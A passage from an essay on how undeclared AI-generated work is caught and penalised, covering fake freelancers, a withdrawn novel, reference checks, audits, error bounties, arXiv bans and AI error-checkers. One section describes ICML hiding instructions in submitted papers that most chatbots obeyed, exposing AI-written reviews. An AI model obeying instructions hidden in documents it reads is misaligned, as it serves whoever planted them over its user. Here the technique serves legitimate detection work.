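The volunteers could not revoke doctorates, and universities did not always agree with them. Düsseldorf took nine months to revoke the doctorate of the education minister, Annette Schavan, after an anonymous blogger accused her in 2012. She resigned, and a court later upheld the revocation. In 2016 Hannover Medical School found plagiarism in the thesis of Ursula von der Leyen, now president of the European Commission, but let her keep the degree because it saw no intent to deceive. The Free University of Berlin only reprimanded the families minister, Franziska Giffey, in 2019, but revoked her doctorate in 2021.

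This model only partly applies to AI, because a chatbot's prose has no original for a wiki to compare it with. Volunteers could still check a thesis's references and quotations, and theses will stay in libraries for decades.

### A freelancer who made up a town

In August 2025 Jacob Furedi, who edits a magazine of long-form reporting called Dispatch, received a pitch from a freelancer named Margaux Blanchard. She offered a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought the prose sounded like ChatGPT, but the idea was perfect for him. He searched for the town, which does not exist, and then asked to see the public records she said she had used. She ignored the request and quoted him a fee.

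Other editors had simply declined the pitch, but Furedi was building a magazine on reporting from real places, and he took the story to Press Gazette, a British trade publication. According to Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Press Gazette's reporter found at least six outlets that had run articles by Blanchard with interviewees nobody could trace. Business Insider took down two essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette asked about them.

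*Wired* had found out three months earlier, by accident. Blanchard could not give enough details for its payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran her article through two AI detectors, which both rated it as probably written by a human. Staff concluded that it was an AI fabrication only after they looked into the people in the story. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that the article had skipped *Wired*'s normal fact-check.

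*Wired* removed the piece in May with a note that it did not meet editorial standards. The note did not mention AI or an invented source, so it did not warn other editors, and Blanchard kept pitching.

One editor exposed Blanchard accidentally. When turning down a pitch, the editor made up an example of the kind of source the magazine wanted, and Blanchard wrote back promising to interview that source. Nobody has established who was behind the name. The people and places have been proven to be invented, and the use of AI is a reasonable inference from the pitches and the speed of the replies.

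A byline links a writer's articles much as a shared image links papers from one paper mill, so a single bad pitch can expose many published stories. An editor at *The Local*, an online magazine in Toronto, traced one such pitch to fake stories in major newsrooms (Nuñez, 2026, *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*). Technology sites deleted articles when they could not confirm that the writers existed (Waugh, 2026, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*). In September 2026 several Canadian sites did the same with articles under the byline "Daniel Robson" (Kestler-D'Amours, 2026, *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona*). An impostor could break the link by changing the byline each time, but would then have no earlier articles to reassure the next editor.

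### A novel withdrawn in a day

Fiction has no sources to check. Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. A division of Hachette, one of the largest publishers, brought it out in Britain that November and planned an American edition for 2026. Many readers liked the book, but some began to say online that it read like AI. Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, ran it through the company's AI detector, which estimated that 78% of the text was AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

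The *New York Times* analysed the horror novel *Shy Girl* with several detection tools and took the results to its publisher, Hachette, in March 2026. Hachette cancelled the American edition a day later, The Washington Times (2026) reported. It also stopped selling the book in Britain after concluding that an AI had generated large portions of it, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. Hachette said it had carried out a thorough review, which may have started before the newspaper contacted it.

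Ballard denies using AI and says an editor was responsible for the passages. A detector could not test that explanation, and a university that punished a student on this evidence might well lose an appeal. Hachette could stop selling the book without proving who had used the AI, but the decision still seriously harmed Ballard, who told the *New York Times* that her name was ruined.

### Where challenges get quick results

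| Setting | Who noticed | Why they cared | Who could act | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research (the Sato fraud) | Outside researchers | Unreliable medical evidence | Journals | Median of 22.1 months |
| Litigation (*Flycatcher*) | Opposing lawyer | Professional duty and his client's case | Judge | Order to explain within two weeks |
| Commissioned report (Deloitte) | Legal academic | A misquoted judge | Client | Refund demand 17 days after the press inquiry |
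| Marketing report (KPMG) | Detection company | Publicity | KPMG | Removal after press questions |
| Government policy (South Africa) | Journalists | A story | Minister | Withdrawal two days after the news report |
| Coursework | Teacher | Fair marks | University | Often months |
| German theses (plagiarism) | Academics and volunteers | Honest degrees, sometimes politics | University | From a week to over two years |
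| Journalism (Blanchard) | Editor | Trust in reporting | Each outlet | Removal in two and a half hours at one outlet |
| Fiction (*Shy Girl*) | Readers | Feeling cheated | Publisher | Withdrawal a day after the newspaper's approach |

These are mostly cases that became news, and nobody has counted the complaints that consulting firms and editors ignored. In each case that was resolved quickly, the complaint reached someone who could withdraw or penalise the work without anyone else's approval, and who would look worse the longer they waited. Outside the courts, that pressure usually came from a journalist. The evidence was also easy to verify, since anyone can check whether a book or a town exists. Among the quick cases, only *Shy Girl* depended on style and detector scores.

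Most of the quick decisions were about the work and didn't settle whether its author was guilty. Business Insider removed two essays without finding out who Margaux Blanchard was. Universities are slow partly because they have to make a finding against a named person, who can appeal. Journals can retract an unreliable paper without such a finding, but many wait for one.

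## What would give someone a reason to look?

An author who thinks about leaving a chatbot's work unchecked and undeclared has to weigh the time saved against the chance of a penalty. That chance has two parts:

chance of a penalty = chance of a challenge × chance that someone acts on it

No one knows how often outsiders challenge undisclosed AI-generated papers or how often journals act on those challenges. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders challenge 10% of such papers and journals act on 39% of the challenges, the share of the Sato and Iwamoto papers that journals had retracted after ten years. The author then faces a 3.9% chance of a penalty. The 39% is probably too high for AI-generated work, because Sato had admitted to fabricating data.

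At those odds, a threat works only if the penalty is about 26 times as large as the gain. An author who saves two days by not checking would have to fear losing more than 51 days' work. Doubling either part of the chance would halve the penalty needed. Most proposals for reform change one part much more than the other:

| Proposal | Chance of a challenge | Chance that someone acts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
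| Automatic reference checks | Much higher, for invented references only | High, because the journal finds the problem itself | Usually just a request to fix the list |
| Random audits | Higher by the share of papers audited | High | Unchanged |
| Paid error-hunting | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Whistleblower awards | Higher, mainly among insiders | Higher where public money is at stake | Higher for the institution |
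| Bans and rejections | Unchanged | May fall, because judges want stronger proof | Higher |
| Penalties on journals | Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged |
| Drafts, data and code | Slightly higher | Higher, because disputes are easier to settle | Unchanged |

The calculation assumes that authors weigh the consequences, but many who publish invented references are careless. A check that catches the mistake will help them more than a threat.

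### Checking every reference list

Topaz and colleagues, who ran the *Lancet* audit, want publishers to check references automatically before publication and to screen papers already in print, according to The Decoder. Reference-checking software looks up each reference's identifier or title in open databases and compares the record with what the author wrote.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried one of these services on 100 references supplied by two AI search tools for academics. It matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works. Some lacked an identifier, and others had appeared under a slightly different title. The test was small and informal, but at the same rate, 1,000 manuscripts with 40 references each would produce 2,800 false flags. If each took five minutes, one person could clear them in about six weeks.

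Checking references is affordable, but the newest chatbots seldom invent them. The databases used for checking are also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of apparently invented works, which a checker might accept as real.

A match also proves only that a work exists. Some newer tools, such as SemanticCite, compare the author's claim with the full text of the source and rate how well it supports the claim. Tay warns that no method can guarantee that a summary is faithful to its source.

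The check is a weak deterrent. If the journal simply returns the manuscript for correction, an author loses little by submitting an unchecked list and letting the journal find the errors.

### Auditing a few papers closely

A journal could instead pick a small share of its accepted papers at random and examine each one thoroughly, asking for the data and opening the cited sources. If it audited 5% of papers and caught every problem in them, the author's chance of a penalty would rise from 3.9% to 8.7%, so the audits would add more to that chance than all the outside challengers together. If the audits caught only half of the problems, the chance would be 6.3%.

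The best evidence that random audits change behaviour comes from taxes. In a Danish experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers, which Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, the authorities audited a random half and later sent randomly selected taxpayers letters threatening audits. Both the audits and the letters made people report more of the income that only they could report, but neither affected income that employers or banks had already reported. Authors resemble people with self-reported income, since no third party reports how they wrote a paper. Unlike tax authorities, though, journals can't impose fines.

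Random selection would also show how common problems are, which the success rates in earlier sections can't do because they all depend on which papers sleuths chose to complain about. And an audited author would have no reason to feel accused.

The main objection is cost, which falls mostly on honest authors and on a journal with little desire to find anything. If reviewers were paid $1,200 per audit, 50 audits a year would cost $60,000, or $60 for each of 1,000 published papers. That is small beside a $2,000 publication fee, but the estimate depends on enough people being willing to do the work at that price.

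### Paying people to find errors

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, suggests that people might not look for errors without an incentive. It copies the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, and pays more for more serious errors, according to the university. Malte Elson, the psychologist who co-founded it, often cites a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that influenced austerity policies in Europe. Nobody had been paid to check the paper. Three years later, a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment and found a mistake in the spreadsheet, as Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts.

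ERROR offers reviewers 250 to 1,000 Swiss francs (roughly $300 to $1,200), plus up to 2,500 francs for finding errors. It planned 100 reviews in four years, but at one count it had finished nine, with eight more under way. Many of the people it approached declined, or agreed and then stopped answering emails. The fee evidently doesn't make up for the days a careful review can take.

Payment also does not make a journal act. After ERROR's first review, the journal's editor decided that the errors needed no correction, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. In the formula, ERROR raises only the chance of a challenge.

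A larger reward would attract more people, including some who use a chatbot to write their reports. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, grew frustrated with AI-generated ones. Sophos, a security company that runs its own bounty programme, says invalid reports were always common and AI has made the problem much worse. ERROR avoids this problem by choosing its reviewers, but that also slows its growth.

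Whistleblower awards can be far larger than ERROR's review fees. Sholto David's $2.6 million award from the Dana-Farber settlement would pay for more than 2,000 reviews at the top basic fee. When news of the settlement came out in December 2025, ERROR wrote that it could not compete with "million-dollar bounties for whistleblowers". But undeclared AI prose alone would seldom qualify for an award.

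Another kind of award encourages authors to check their own work. In August 2026, the Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), the parent organisation of Retraction Watch, gave its first Ctrl-Z Awards to researchers who had retracted their own papers. One winner had discovered the errors as a PhD student. Such a prize may make retracting a paper look less like an admission of wrongdoing, but it goes to only a few people and can't remove the harm of a retraction early in a career.

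### Bans for authors who do not check

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint archive arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a chatbot's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover instruction to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers.

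arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint about a paper that is already online. According to heise online, authors get no warning, but a moderator has to document the violation and arXiv has to confirm it before imposing a ban. Authors can appeal. After a ban, arXiv may accept an author's papers only once a reputable journal or conference has accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement applies in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and typically ends after three papers.

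The main weakness of arXiv's rule is the number of cases. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson asks whether arXiv really intends to punish authors for thousands of manuscripts a year, when each author can appeal. If it punishes only a few, he says, authors will have little reason to change their habits.

In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references are untraceable rose by about 3.6 percentage points after chatbots spread. At that rate, the more than 30,000 submissions arXiv received in March 2026 would have included over 1,000 additional cases. If each case took an hour, including appeals, handling them would take about seven full-time staff.

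The ban may also fall mainly on people who have never heard of it. Zhao and colleagues found that last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and were much more likely to have published none. By 2025 they had nearly caught up in output. Having to pass peer review first is a heavy penalty for a newcomer who relies on arXiv, but a paper mill can avoid it by putting another client's name on the next manuscript. Anna Abalkina, who studies mills at the Free University of Berlin, still supports the ban as a measure against them, and points out that legitimate authors can appeal.

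Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a vocal minority of academics who object to any penalty for a chatbot's inventions in their papers. That position is hard to defend because readers have nobody else to hold responsible. A better objection is that a one-year penalty is too long for a first mistake, especially when most affected papers have only one or two invented references. arXiv's answer is Dietterich's argument that if the authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is persuasive when the leftover chatbot text concerns the data, but less so when a chatbot garbled one entry while formatting the bibliography.

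The most important part of the rule may be that arXiv usually holds all listed authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. This gives each co-author a reason to read the references before submission. Invented references are less common in papers by larger teams, perhaps because more readers catch more mistakes, though larger teams may also have more experienced members.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

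The machine-learning conference ICML is a case where the chance of a penalty was high. In 2026 it let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed limited help. No reviewer who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under the ban. The organisers then used the hidden marks in the submitted papers, described earlier, to find reviews that a chatbot had written.

Agarwal and colleagues report that they caught 506 reviewers breaking a ban they had agreed to. Of these, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because AI had written more than half of their reviews. According to its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML may also share the names of people who break its ethics rules with other conferences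 and journals that ask for them.

In tests before the deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's answer therefore had perhaps an 80% chance of being penalized, about 20 times the 3.9% in the example. Hundreds of people still broke the rule, although the method was public for almost the whole review period. Presumably many did not know about it, so the risk of a penalty could not deter them.

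ICML's rule was also easier to enforce than most journals' rules. Each reviewer had accepted a simple ban, so the organisers did not need to decide how much AI help was too much. They also said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The rejections also caused harm. Some papers already had a full set of reviews when ICML rejected them, and other papers lost reviews that someone had to replace. Co-authors lost their paper because of one person's conduct as a reviewer, which is a harsher form of the joint responsibility that arXiv imposes. That risk gives co-authors a reason to ask how a colleague is reviewing.

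### Making journals answer

Penalizing journals can make it more likely that someone acts on bad papers. After Clarivate delisted *Bioengineered*, for example, its publisher retracted more papers in a month than it had in the previous three years. Delisting is crude, however, because it also hurts honest authors who published in the journal. If databases judge journals by how many bad papers come to light, they also give editors a reason to ignore complaints.

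Databases could instead penalise journals that leave complaints unanswered, as many journals apparently did with complaints from Grey and colleagues. A database could require journals to publish the date of each documented complaint and the date of their decision, and drop journals that regularly miss a deadline. Retracting a paper would then count in a journal's favour. One objection is that journals would dismiss weak and strong complaints alike to meet the deadline, so someone would have to review a sample of the decisions.

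Dropping only obscure journals would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates of invented references in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, but no steady trend in between. Many well-regarded journals therefore have the same problem.

These penalties do not reduce what authors gain by publishing quickly. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told Retraction Watch that academic pressures create a "perverse incentive for fast science". Journals and sleuths cannot change how researchers are judged, but if employers and funders considered a few selected papers instead of a long list, authors would gain less from an unchecked paper, and a smaller penalty could outweigh that gain.

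### Asking for drafts, data and code

Editors can act more easily when they have more than the finished text. The evidence for this mostly concerns data and predates chatbots. Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, the editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, reported in 2020 that he had asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts. Authors withdrew 21 of them, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. Some authors may have had the data and withdrawn to avoid the work, but the requests stopped 40 papers without an accusation of fraud.

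In a similar comparison published in 2021, John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, judged that 44% of the clinical trials for which he had each patient's data contained false data, compared with 2% of those for which he had only the manuscript. The gap overstates how much patient data helps, because the journal sometimes requested the data when editors already had doubts. It is still large enough to suggest that most fabrication cannot be detected from the paper alone.

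For AI authorship, the equivalents are drafts and version histories, which NeurIPS demanded from some authors in 2026. These help honest authors who kept them, but not someone who wrote offline or deleted old files. A determined cheat can also create a plausible history by pasting a chatbot's text into a document in stages.

Data and code are harder to fake, but they do not show who did the work, because an AI that ran a real analysis also has real code to hand over. A journal that asks for code is therefore checking whether the result holds up.

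### AI as the checker

Until recently, checking whether a result holds up required an expert. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, two economists at the University of Zurich, used AI to produce 1,000 studies of government policies between January and April 2026 and could not afford to have people read them all. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they classified the errors such studies can contain, then measured how many of those errors different AI systems could find.

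A system's recall is the share of errors it finds. The first models trained to reason step by step had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026, about 18 months later, the best systems found about five errors in six, and in July one found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, and the systems' confidence scores were too inaccurate to show which findings a person could safely skip. Real papers often contain several errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers from leading AI conferences. It found an average of 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts checked 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed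 263, or 83%.

At 83% accuracy, a scan of all 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would produce about 31,000 alleged mistakes, about 5,200 of them false. Answering all 31,000 at half an hour each would keep eight people busy for a year. Many of the real mistakes would be too minor to affect a paper's conclusions, and a correction for each would make the serious ones harder to find.

People who offer rewards for finding errors can already be overwhelmed by AI-generated reports. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long rewarded readers who find errors in his books. In November 2026 Newsroom America reported that he had temporarily stopped accepting reports because readers with chatbots could produce them faster than he could check them. Yet some of those reports are surely right. In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors in his online notes,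 and an AI agent claimed the money in September 2026, according to FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*.

Cheap checks do not by themselves give a journal a reason to look. In the invented example from the section on gatekeepers, a journal saved $210,000 a year by not checking. If AI made the checks free, the journal would still lose $120,000 in fees and goodwill by rejecting the bad papers it found, compared with $10,000 if it waited for outsiders to expose one. It would start to gain from checking only if outsiders exposed 12 of its 50 bad papers a year instead of one. That is no longer far-fetched, since outsiders can use the same tools. AI may therefore change journals' behaviour more by helping outsiders than by helping editors.

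This works only if the challengers check their own reports first. A journal could reasonably refuse a list of a checker's raw findings, but it should still answer someone who has confirmed one serious error and explains why it matters.

### Policing truth or authorship?

AI checkers look for mistakes regardless of who made them. Some people think gatekeepers should do the same and stop asking whether an AI wrote a paper. Readers of a medical study need to know whether the treatment works, and a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether a person or a chatbot typed it. Errors can also be proved, whereas accusations of AI authorship often rest on uncertain evidence and can harm honest authors. Punishing undeclared AI use also favors authors who hide it well.

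Some recent enforcement follows this view. ACL rejected papers with invented references whether a person or a chatbot had invented them. arXiv bans authors for failing to check their work, so those who check everything carefully can use as much AI as they like without risking a ban.

Many claims cannot be checked from the outside. An AI can recalculate a regression from public data, but it can't tell whether an interview took place or a mouse existed. For such claims, readers depend on someone who was there and will answer questions. An author who conceals that a model drafted the results section deprives readers and the editor of a reason to check that section more closely.

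Disclosure also affects credit. A degree certifies what the student can do, so an essay written by a chatbot defeats its purpose even if the essay is correct. Employers and funders also use papers to judge people. Even correct references can distort credit. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the genuine references favoured already productive and highly cited authors more than the reference lists of similar papers did. They suggest that chatbots had recommended many of these works. Such a list would pass any accuracy check, but a reader who knew a model had compiled it might look for what it left out.

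The argument for policing authorship is strongest where the work serves as evidence of a person's ability or experience, such as work submitted for a degree or a reporter's account of a visit. It is weakest for a reproducible analysis, where anyone can rerun the code. Most journal articles fall in between, since they report findings and also help their authors get jobs.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and said it would reject papers that used them extensively without disclosure. It also held authors responsible for false claims, whether or not they had used AI.
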